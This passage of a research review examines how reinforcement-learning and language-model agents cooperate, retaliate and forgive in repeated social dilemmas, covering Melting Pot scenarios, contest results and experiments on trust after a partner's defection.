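An agent at 0° is selfish, one at a large positive angle is prosocial, and one at a negative angle is competitive. For the two-player games, the researchers trained four partners, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. They then froze these partners and trained a selfish agent with them.

Working through the formula for a single round shows why the partners did not differ in the way that mattered. The table uses the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

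| Partner's angle | If the agent cooperates: value of cooperating / defecting | If the agent defects: value of cooperating / defecting | Better move for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 2.12 / 4.83 | −1.29 / 0.71 | Always defect |
| 0° | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Always defect |
| 60° | 4.10 / 2.50 | 4.33 / 1.37 | Always cooperate |
| 75° | 3.67 / 1.29 | 4.83 / 1.22 | Always cooperate |

Each partner has one move that is better whatever the agent does. No orientation that gives an agent's own reward positive weight would make it reciprocate in a single round of this game. With an orientation between about 14° and 34°, it would defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. The partners could still have learned to reciprocate because they met repeatedly, but Madhushani and colleagues found that they learned only unconditional strategies. The best response to all of them was to defect,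 and the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone.

The same method produced different behavior in two other games. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 points each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and a defector gets 2 whatever its partner does. The agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, and the agent tended to do that. In both games, the best move depends on the partner's move, even when the partner's behavior is fixed.

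With unfamiliar partners, the agent trained with varied partners did slightly better in the Stag Hunt than one trained with selfish partners, scoring 0.876 against 0.856 on a scale where 1 is the best result of any agent tested. In Chicken it did worse, at 0.696 against 0.745. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents always defected, yet their scores differed by about 0.04, which the researchers could not explain. That gap is about twice the advantage in the Stag Hunt, and the averages come from only three training runs.

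To illustrate what was missing, Baker describes a pool of partners in which half always defect and half play tit-for-tat. An agent trained with this pool should learn to reciprocate, because the two kinds of partner have different best responses. Replacing the tit-for-tat players with unconditional cooperators would make the partners' behavior look more varied but remove the reason to reciprocate.

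### Noise and punishment in recent experiments

Weis and colleagues used varied partners to produce cooperation. Other researchers in 2026 tried to keep agents cooperating when a partner's behavior is noisy, mostly by changing how the agent learns or how it judges its partner.

In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) study two agents that learn a repeated Stag Hunt together. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. One agent's exploration can make the other less likely to cooperate, and if the chance of cooperation falls below this threshold, ordinary learning lowers it further.

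Making the agent more cautious doesn't help. The safe choice always pays 2 points, while cooperating pays 4 or nothing, so an agent that dislikes variable rewards needs an even more reliable partner before it will cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues therefore leave the reward alone and reduce the size of the agent's learning steps when its partner is unpredictable. Each step is multiplied by

1 / (1 + β × p(1 − p))

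where p is a running estimate of the partner's chance of cooperating and β sets the strength of the effect. If β is 4, a partner that cooperates half of the time cuts the agent's learning steps to 50% of their normal size. One that cooperates 95% of the time reduces them only to 84%.

In their experiments, this method kept cooperation near 100% under severe partner noise, while standard learners and learners with prosocial rewards stopped cooperating. It worked less well when the partner's behavior changed too much, so the researchers made β adjust during training. If a partner switched permanently to defection, the agent would learn most slowly while its estimate passed through one half, then faster as the partner became predictable again.

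This makes the agent more patient over training, but not necessarily within an episode. Each agent in the model has a single probability of cooperating and no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot forgive a particular defection. The partner mix stays the same, and the patience comes entirely from the learning rule.

Cooperation can break down even when agents judge their partners accurately. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), two agents estimate each other's intentions from moves that sometimes go wrong. If one becomes suspicious and retaliates, the other correctly recognizes the hostility and retaliates too. The same type of agent has only temporary setbacks with a fixed tit-for-tat partner, because that partner has no suspicions to reinforce. An agent that recovers with scripted partners may therefore not recover with a copy of itself.

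Another approach builds punishment into the agent. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains a separate network to predict which of a co-player's possible actions would harm the agent most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a probability higher than one divided by the number of possible actions, which is 12.5% when there are eight. The researchers freeze the network before training the agent's policy.

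This detector responds to harm instead of unfamiliarity, so a strange but harmless move need not provoke the agent. But it cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack if both do the same damage. Any retaliation also comes partly from the researchers' definition of defection, so it is weak evidence of what agents would learn from varied partners alone.

### Which differences between partners mattered?

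The table separates what each of the four main experiments tested from what it leaves open about tolerance.

| Experiment | Tested change | Effect in the prisoner's dilemma | Evidence on recovery after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues | Adding random fixed partners and hiding co-players' identities | Cooperation replaced mutual defection | Extorters became cooperative; no test of an isolated defection |
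| Anastassacos and colleagues | Choosing partners by their last move | Cooperation and tit-for-tat replaced defection | The main strategy forgives once a partner cooperates, but can punish third parties |
| Baker | Random shared rewards, with different information for each agent | Reciprocity replaced defection | No test |
| Madhushani and colleagues | Frozen partners with different social preferences | Agents still always defected | None, since agents had no cooperation to withdraw |

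The clearest causal evidence concerns what agents know about their partners. Revealing identities ended cooperation in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool, and giving both agents identical information ended it in Baker's experiment. In both cases, agents reciprocated when they had to learn about their partner from its moves. Partner selection worked differently, by making an agent's record affect who played with it later.

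The role of partners that respond to the agent is less certain. Agents learned to reciprocate in the experiments where at least some partners answered cooperation with cooperation, but not in the one where every partner acted the same way whatever the agent did. This fits best-response theory, but the experiments also differed in their games, algorithms and memory, and none varied only how strongly the partners reciprocated. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, whether reciprocity survived depended even on the spread of learning rates.

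There is even less evidence about which partners teach an agent to restore cooperation. Two extorters can escape mutual defection because each gains when it starts to forgive, but this requires a partner that responds to forgiveness by cooperating more. A partner that has permanently switched to defection won't respond that way, and none of the four pools was designed to include partners that make such a switch mid-game. The agents could learn from these pools whether a partner was worth cooperating with, but had little opportunity to learn when to revise that judgment.

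## Benchmarks with scripted partners who retaliate, forgive or switch

A designer can script a partner to change its behavior instead of waiting for a trained partner to do so. Melting Pot includes several such partners. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, one partner never forgives a defection, one defects by accident, one permanently turns against the agent, and one exploits the agent until the agent punishes it.

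### Testing agents with strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the Melting Pot benchmark in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Researchers can train agents in a game however they like, but never with the test partners. In the test, trained agents fill some of the places and test partners fill the rest. The agents' weights stay fixed, so the agents can adjust to a partner only by using what they observe during the test. Each combination of a game and a set of partners is called a scenario.

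The score is the trained agents' average reward per episode. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the held-out partners' rewards separately, because those rewards may indicate how the agents would affect people.

To build the more complicated partners for version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues first trained a network to pursue several simple goals, such as collecting a particular resource, switching the goal at random intervals. They then wrote a short script that controls which goal the network pursues and when, for example so that it cooperates until the other player defects. The test partners are therefore trained to change their behavior mid-episode, but the agents being tested may never have met a partner that does this.

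### Ten partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the game, two players move around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive points based on the mix of colors each is carrying. Both start every round with one resource of each color, so a player who collects five green ones counts as six-sevenths cooperative. Two such players get 2.84 points each, slightly less than the usual 3 for mutual cooperation. If one collects five red resources instead, it gets 4.16 and the other gets 0.59.

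An agent can't see what its partner is carrying. It has to watch what the partner collects or work it out from its own rewards, so it may misread the partner's move. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps, which is usually enough for trained agents to play more than 50 rounds.

The table lists the ten scenarios, with the responses that Agapiou and colleagues recommend or describe as optimal.

| Scenario | Partner | Suitable response |
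|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cooperates or always defects, drawn at random | Defect |
| 1 | Always cooperates | Defect |
| 2 | Always defects | Defect |
| 3 | Hair-trigger grim: defects forever after one defection | Cooperate |
| 4 | Two-strikes grim: defects forever after two defections | Cooperate |
| 5 | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, and forgive |
| 6 | Tit-for-tat that sometimes defects without cause | Cooperate, and forgive more readily |
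| 7 | Cooperates for a while, then switches to defection | Cooperate until the switch, then defect |
| 8 | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate |
| 9 | As in 8, but sometimes defects without cause afterwards | Punish, then cooperate and forgive |

An agent doesn't know which partner it has. It could defect once against the two-strikes partner without penalty, but doing so against the hair-trigger partner would end cooperation, so Agapiou and colleagues think it is better in practice to cooperate with both.

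Only scenario 7 has a partner that changes permanently for reasons unrelated to the agent's play. The partners in scenarios 0 to 2 never change, the noisy partners deviate from their rule but return to it, and the rest change only in response to the agent's actions.

### What simple strategies would score

The scores of simple strategies show how much the right response varies. The next table assumes 50 rounds, ordinary cooperate-or-defect moves, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The noisy partner defects in 10% of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate, and the switching partner changes after round 25. The exploiter cooperates in the round after it is first punished and copies the agent's previous move from then on.

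| Agent's strategy | Hair-trigger grim | Noisy tit-for-tat | Switches to defection | Exploits until punished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 135 | 75 | 0 | 90 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 150 | 128 | 91 | 142 | 128 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 90 | 99 | 121 | 115 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 70 | 99 | 53 | 93 |
| Always defect | 54 | 54 | 150 | 54 | 78 |

With the noisy partner, tit-for-tat earns 45 points less than unconditional cooperation, because every accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation. With the switching partner, it earns 24 points more than unconditional cooperation. Scoring well against the exploiter requires both punishment and forgiveness, and grim trigger does badly because it keeps punishing the partner after it has started cooperating.

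Generous tit-for-tat has the highest average even though it never detects that a partner has changed permanently. It still cooperates in a third of the rounds after the switch. A high average across these scenarios is therefore weak evidence that an agent detects policy shifts.

The switching column is even more misleading by itself. It covers the only scenario with a permanent, unprovoked switch, yet an agent can get the top score there by ignoring its partner and always defecting. Such an agent exploits the partner for the first 25 rounds and is already defecting when the partner switches.

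Averaging over more partners doesn't fix this. Across all ten scenarios, on the same assumptions, always-defect earns about 93 points per episode and always-cooperate about 89, so the average barely distinguishes an agent that exploits every partner from one that never retaliates.

### The same switch in other games

Melting Pot's Stag Hunt and Chicken also have a partner that cooperates for a while and then switches. In these games, the agent's best move changes when the partner does, so an agent that never changes its move loses points either before or after the switch. The table again assumes 50 rounds with a switch after round 25. The last column is for an agent that plays its best move but notices the switch one round late.

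| Game | Always cooperate | Always defect | Best move, one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| Stag Hunt | 100 | 100 | 148 |
| Chicken | 125 | 125 | 173 |

Stag Hunt and Chicken are therefore better tests of whether an agent responds to a switch. They also require opposite responses. When its partner stops cooperating, the agent should stop too in Stag Hunt but start cooperating in Chicken, where two defectors get nothing.

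A harmless change can also look hostile at first. In Clean Up, seven players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and any player can remove another from the game for 50 steps. In one scenario, the four held-out partners alternate between 200 steps of eating and 200 steps of cleaning, starting with eating. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents may conclude during the first 200 steps that these partners will never clean, and then focus on punishing them.

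### How much provocation a Coins partner accepts

Coins has the most precisely defined punishments. Two players pick up coins, and each player owns one of the two colors. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means taking only your own color. In three of the seven scenarios, the partners always cooperate, always defect, or do one of the two at random. In the other four, the partner punishes the player for taking the partner's color.

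| Partner | What triggers punishment | What the partner then does |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Three stolen coins within 150 steps | Takes coins of both colors for 150 steps |
| Harsh | One stolen coin | Takes coins of both colors for 100 steps |
| Generous, with spite | Three stolen coins within 150 steps | Goes after the agent's coins for 75 steps, then takes both colors for 75 |
| Harsh, with spite | One stolen coin within 100 steps | Goes after the agent's coins for 50 steps, then takes both colors for 50 if the agent has stopped stealing |

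Under the thresholds Agapiou and colleagues set, an agent could steal two coins from a generous partner in every 150 steps without being punished, gaining 2 points while the partner loses 4. Their claim that the agent maximizes its score with all four partners by taking only its own coins is therefore not quite true of the generous ones. Tit-for-two-tats can be exploited the same way in the prisoner's dilemma.

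Stealing from the harsh partners rarely benefits the agent. It gains 1 point from the theft but loses 2 every time its partner takes one of its coins during the punishment. Episodes can be as short as 300 steps, so 100 steps of punishment may take up a third of the game.

If the agent responds to the spiteful generous partner's punishment by stealing three more coins within 150 steps, the punishment starts again. To restore cooperation, the agent has to accept the punishment without retaliating, as contrite tit-for-tat does. These partners test whether an agent can avoid starting a conflict and end one that it started. They never punish an agent that has done nothing wrong, so they don't test whether it tolerates an unprovoked change in a partner's behavior.

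### Results for standard algorithms

Agapiou and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, an actor-critic method and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated the training three times. They also trained "prosocial" versions that learned from the group's average reward instead of their own.

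To compare games with different reward scales, they converted the results to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (agent's reward − worst agent's reward) / (best agent's reward − worst agent's reward)

Agents trained directly with the test partners usually score best, and agents that act at random usually score worst. The actor-critic method had the highest average across the benchmark, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The prosocial versions did worse overall but were among the best in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt.

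The results for individual scenarios appear as learning curves of average reward over training. These curves can show that an agent earned more with the noisy partner than with the switching one, but not whether the agent forgave a slip or how soon it reacted to the switch.

In Coins, even the relative scores are misleading. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. The algorithms all appear to do well because the random agent they are compared with did so badly.

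For example, suppose a partner takes 100 coins, half of them the agent's color, while a random agent takes none. The random agent scores −100. An agent that competes for coins as well as the partner does but ignores their color scores about 0, because the points it gains from taking coins offset the points it loses when the partner takes coins of the agent's color. If the best agent scores 20, the agent that ignores color gets a converted score of 0.83 without ever cooperating.

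### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report what happened when outside teams competed on the benchmark. The 2023 contest used Clean Up and three other games:

- an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players can choose whom to interact with;
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players grow berries faster if they agree on one color, but disagree about which;
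- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls and can eliminate one another.

During development, 73 teams submitted agents and could test them on 22 public scenarios. Twenty-three teams reached the final, where the organizers ran 80 episodes of each of 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 beat the best standard algorithm.

The final was not a completely fresh test, because for ten days beforehand teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. The organizers also concluded that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than expected.

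The winning entry used hand-written rules and no learning. In Territory, its agents opened with a fixed sequence of actions to recognize one another, and they treated any neighbor that didn't perform it as an outsider. This is a practical example of the secret handshake that Loftin and colleagues analyzed, except that here the insiders used it to single out strangers. In one recorded game, two trained agents eliminated the only held-out partner and then shared the territory.

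In the prisoner's dilemma, the winner's agents preferred red resources, which stand for defection. Once they had at least two of either color, they interacted with the nearest available player. They kept no record of how anyone had behaved, so they couldn't forgive, retaliate or respond to a change. This approach doesn't seem to have worked well either. Trivedi and colleagues estimated eight entries' abilities in each game, and the winner's was the lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, though its results in other games won it the contest.

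Another leading team, rookie, combined learning with rules written in advance. It gave each agent a fixed strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperation or defection. The team thought the grim partners in this game encouraged defection. One reason may be that the game has eight players, and defections by any of them count toward a grim partner's limit. A three-strikes partner turns against everybody after the third defection, whoever committed it, so an agent that holds back may just leave the unpunished defections to others.

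Across the top 12 entries, high scores often went with low rewards for the held-out partners, and this was worse for hand-written policies than for learned ones. The organizers had assumed that learned policies would not exploit the difference between teammates and outsiders, but they had not allowed for hand-written policies, whose designers found loopholes. The organizers concluded that future contests should also measure effects on everyone's welfare and rank teams separately in each game, so that nobody could win by excelling in only a few. They planned to use language-model agents in the next contest.

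### Did higher scores go with prosocial ability?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the abilities behind the contest scores. The organizers had labeled each scenario with its social demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and those not associated with lower scores, then estimated how well each entry met each demand.

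Their model gives an entry a base rate and an ability for each demand, all between 0 and 1. The model predicts the entry's score for a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario includes that demand, and the base rate if it doesn't. The table applies the model to one of the winning team's entries and a lower-ranked entry from Team 4.

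| | Winning team's entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Predicted score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Predicted score if only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Predicted score if only forgiveness is needed | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The winning team's entry does better when a scenario requires no social skills, but its predicted score halves when reciprocity is needed. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern across the entries. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. The researchers suggest that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

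The difference in forgiveness between these two entries is not reliable. Their plausible ranges overlap widely (0.65 to 0.97 for the winning team's entry and 0.55 to 0.83 for Team 4's), and the study found no significant differences in forgiveness between entries. The estimates may be imprecise because some of the demands were present in few scenarios. We therefore can't tell from the contest which kind of training produced more forgiving agents.

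The reciprocity estimates are based on how much reward an entry earned in scenarios labeled as needing reciprocity, not on counts of how often its agents returned a favor or a defection. The model also doesn't account for which game each scenario belongs to, so the winning team's low estimate may partly reflect its poor play in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Testing the same partner with and without a switch

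A better test would compare how an agent behaves toward two partners that are identical until one of them changes. Melting Pot's scripted partners would suit this, because a script can give them a new goal at any point.

1. Let the agent play a cooperative partner until both have cooperated for 20 rounds, and record how often they get that far.
2. Save the state of the game, including the agent's memory.
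3. Continue from the saved state many times in each of four ways: the partner carries on as before, defects once, defects from then on, or does something unfamiliar but harmless, such as waiting in a corner before the next round.
4. Compare how often the agent defects in each version.

All four versions share the same history, so any consistent difference in the agent's behavior must come from what the partner did after the saved point. The harmless version tests whether the agent retaliates against behavior just because it is unfamiliar. The other versions distinguish an agent that tolerates a slip from one that fails to notice a permanent switch.

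The table shows how many more times, on average, the agent defects in the ten rounds after its partner's first defection than it would if the partner kept cooperating. In the middle column, the partner defects once and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The last strategy cooperates until its partner has defected three times in a row, then defects until the partner cooperates again.

| Agent's strategy | After one defection | After a permanent switch |
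|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 10 |
| Retaliate after three in a row | 0 | 8 |

Always-cooperate and the last strategy look equally tolerant after a single defection, but only the last strategy stops cooperating with a partner that permanently switches to defection. Grim trigger reacts the same way to a single defection as to a permanent switch. Always-defect is missing because it never reaches 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, whatever its average reward.

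The test would still need to measure exploitability, since a partner could repeatedly defect twice and then cooperate once without triggering the last strategy's retaliation. Running the test in Chicken as well would show whether an agent retaliates out of habit, because retaliating against a permanent defector in that game only lowers the agent's score.

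## Language-model agents in repeated and mixed-motive games

Small networks learn how to treat partners from the games they play in training. A language model is first trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, and that text already includes a great deal about cooperation and betrayal. Researchers describe the game's rules in a prompt, add the record of earlier rounds and ask the model for a choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to its partner only by using the information in the prompt. There is much more evidence about how language models play without training on games than about how training with varied partners changes their play.

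### GPT-4 after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. The prompt called the two options F and J so that loaded words could not influence the choice. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, which is how the grim trigger strategy would play. The result was the same when the researchers reordered or relabeled the options, or changed the points to dollars or coins.

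Defecting in the remaining nine rounds was the highest-scoring response, although it also looks like a grudge. With the usual payoffs, defecting nine times against a partner that always cooperates earns 45 points, while cooperating earns 27. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it exactly how the program would play. The test is also weak evidence about policy shifts, because the partner defected in the opening round, before the two had cooperated at all.

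Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes was enough to make it start cooperating again in round 3. Whether it resumed cooperation therefore depended on what it was told about the partner's reliability.

Instructions about character also affect cooperation. In the five-round games of *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100% of the time. The rate fell below 20% when one of the two was told to be selfish, and players of either kind seldom cooperated again after both had defected. Some models of the period were more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in this game.

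A model may also recognize the game and play according to descriptions of it in its training data. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected under the original payoffs. After the researchers flipped the payoff table, it defected 70% of the time when it answered directly but only 35% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning identified the task as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, though the prompt never named it, and filled in some of the game's usual payoffs from memory. A model that retaliates may likewise be reproducing a famous strategy, regardless of what its partner is like.

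### Longer records, less cooperation

Ten rounds are too few to show whether a relationship recovers. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model. They tested seven openly available models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. They prompted each player to maximize its long-term reward and told it the chance of another round, for example 99%. They also varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

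Most models tended to defect when they had no record. Models cooperated when they had a short record, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the record grew longer. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
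| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Forgetting a defection has a similar effect to forgiving it. If one copy defects by chance and neither defects again, the defection drops out of a two-round record after two rounds. An 80-round record keeps it visible for 80 rounds, along with any retaliation it provoked. Results also varied much more between runs when the record was long, which suggests that early accidents sometimes determined the course of the whole game.

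To test whether prompt length alone caused the decline, Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everybody had cooperated, and cooperation largely returned. Asking the models to answer without reasoning also often reduced the decline. The researchers counted words in the models' written reasoning and found more language about long-term benefits in settings where cooperation was stable. They attribute the decline to the loss of this long-term focus rather than to growing suspicion, although their count of suspicious language also rose with longer records.

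Each model in these games plays with a copy of itself, so one that fails might still recover with a more patient partner. The games also don't include a partner whose behavior shifts for reasons unrelated to the other player's moves.

### Partners that break an established pattern

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the experimenters controlled the partner's moves for two rounds. Each agent chose an amount, and a higher choice reduced the other's profit. The paper's equations imply that their combined profit is highest when each chooses 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters raised the partner's choice to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5. In round 7, they lowered it to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

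Most of that retaliation was in the agent's own interest. The most profitable response to a partner playing 5.625 is about 4.69, so the agent gave up very little profit by punishing its partner. Its return to 3.75 is better evidence of forgiveness, because it could have earned more by exploiting the partner's concession. But the partner had gone well below the cooperative level, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have forgiven a partner that only returned to 3.75.

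In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had a language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner whose strategy changed midway. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the full record of play. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the model's cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Cooperating again with a constant defector only loses points, though Singh and colleagues treat the recovery as adaptation.

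Their comparison with people is hard to use because the reported figures conflict. In their table, the best model's recovery time is 3.7 rounds and that of ten human participants is 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the humans adapted 24.5 rounds sooner. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.01 and a cooperation rate of 66.8% for the model. At these payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.66, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds.

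A measure from *SODE* (2026) would make such results easier to compare. It is a model's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation minus its chance of cooperating after its partner has exploited it, much like Wolfe and Plotkin's degree of reciprocity. The difference is 1 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so the measure shows whether a model retaliates but not for how long. *SODE* treats a small difference as a failure to respond to exploitation, but after a partner's single slip, a small difference could equally reflect sensible patience.

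### Checking up on a teammate that failed

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of lost and regained trust, using a game with a shared goal. Three copies of a model worked with a scripted teammate to find a four-part password, and each player knew one part. An agent could pay a coin to check another part for itself, or trust its teammates and submit a password. A wrong password killed the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated a player at random.

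Chen measured a model's trust by how many fewer checks it made than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game over sequences of eleven games. The last column shows sequences in which the scripted teammate gave a wrong answer in the first game and was reliable afterwards.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed once, in game 1 |
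|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models learned to rely on a reliable teammate. After an early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it would with a new teammate, while Sonnet checked no more than it would have without the failure. Opus and GPT-5.1 fell in between.

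In another schedule, which comes closer to a policy shift, the teammate was reliable for three games, failed in two and then recovered. In the games where the teammate answered correctly, Opus averaged 2.51 checks and Sonnet 2.87. Both averages are higher than with a teammate that never failed but far lower than without memory, so the failures only partly reduced the models' trust.

Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the single early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. The two Claude models continued to spread their checks across the team, including players that had made no mistakes.

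Two failures in a row did more lasting damage than two far apart. With Sonnet, the teammate that had failed received 57% of the checks after consecutive failures but 24% after separate ones. Chen argues that this departs from simply counting evidence, since the number of failures was the same. But the difference is reasonable for an agent that allows for changes in a teammate's policy, because a run of failures suggests such a change, while scattered failures look like slips.

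Extra checking costs the agent a coin but does not harm the teammate, so it is not retaliation. Too much checking still hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly ever reduced its checking, did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for failing to submit a password. With only ten runs for each schedule of failures, the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

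### Guessing a partner's strategy in words

An agent's designers can also add machinery for working out what a partner is doing. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around GPT-4 that writes down hypotheses such as "this player copies my last move". It uses each hypothesis to predict the partner's next choice, then updates the hypothesis's value V:

new V = V + 0.3 × (result − V)

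The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis's value V exceeds 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis and stops generating new ones. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass 0.7. If its value has reached 1, a single wrong prediction lowers it to 0.4, and the agent starts looking for alternatives. Two correct predictions then bring it back above 0.7. In principle, this is a good design for a partner that may make a mistake or change strategy.

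Cross and colleagues tested the agent with the scripted partners in Melting Pot's repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table compares its average reward over five episodes with those of two simpler GPT-4 agents, ReAct and Reflexion, and of OPRE, the reinforcement learning method from the Melting Pot tests. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model generates a critique of its own play.

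| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 21.9 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Hair-trigger grim | 31.6 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 25.1 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished | 42.1 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 38.7 |

Hypothetical Minds did very well with tit-for-tat, and Cross and colleagues report that it forgave enough to avoid the cycles of retaliation that the simpler agents fell into. It also punished the exploitative partner and then returned to cooperation. It scored much lower with the hair-trigger partner than with tit-for-tat, although steady cooperation should score about the same with both, so it must usually have set off that partner's permanent retaliation.

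Hypothetical Minds did worst with the partner that switches. OPRE scored higher there, partly because it moves around the map faster than any of the GPT-4 agents. To allow for this difference, we can compare each agent's score with the switching partner to its own score with a constant defector. ReAct, Reflexion and OPRE each earned 3 to 4.4 points more with the switching partner, as expected, because that partner cooperates at first. Hypothetical Minds earned 1 point less. It probably kept cooperating for too long after the switch, though average rewards can't confirm this.

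The agent handled switches well in a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors. It averaged 40.6 and 48.5 points in two scenarios where opponents often change strategy, compared with 30.9 and 9.0 for the next-best agents. Those opponents change after one or two rounds, before the agent can have made four correct predictions, so it hardly ever had to give up a hypothesis it already relied on. It would have to do that with a partner who stops cooperating.

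### The Concordia contest

The successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest put language-model agents into social situations described in text (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams entered agents, all using the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the surrounding code that managed memory, prompts and planning.

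The contest had five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and a reality show built from games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The final used 14 held-out scenarios with new places, times and partners. Some of these partners were stubborn or cooperated only conditionally. In "resident" scenarios, copies of a team's agent formed the majority, and in "visitor" scenarios a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents.

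The score depended on how far the players achieved cooperation, and ranged from a theoretical minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1. The average was 0.426. Average scores were near 0.9 in one scenario and well below 0.5 in most. The agents had moderate success in negotiation tasks, but only five entries clearly beat a simple "rational agent" that the organizers used for comparison.

Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the abilities it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior.

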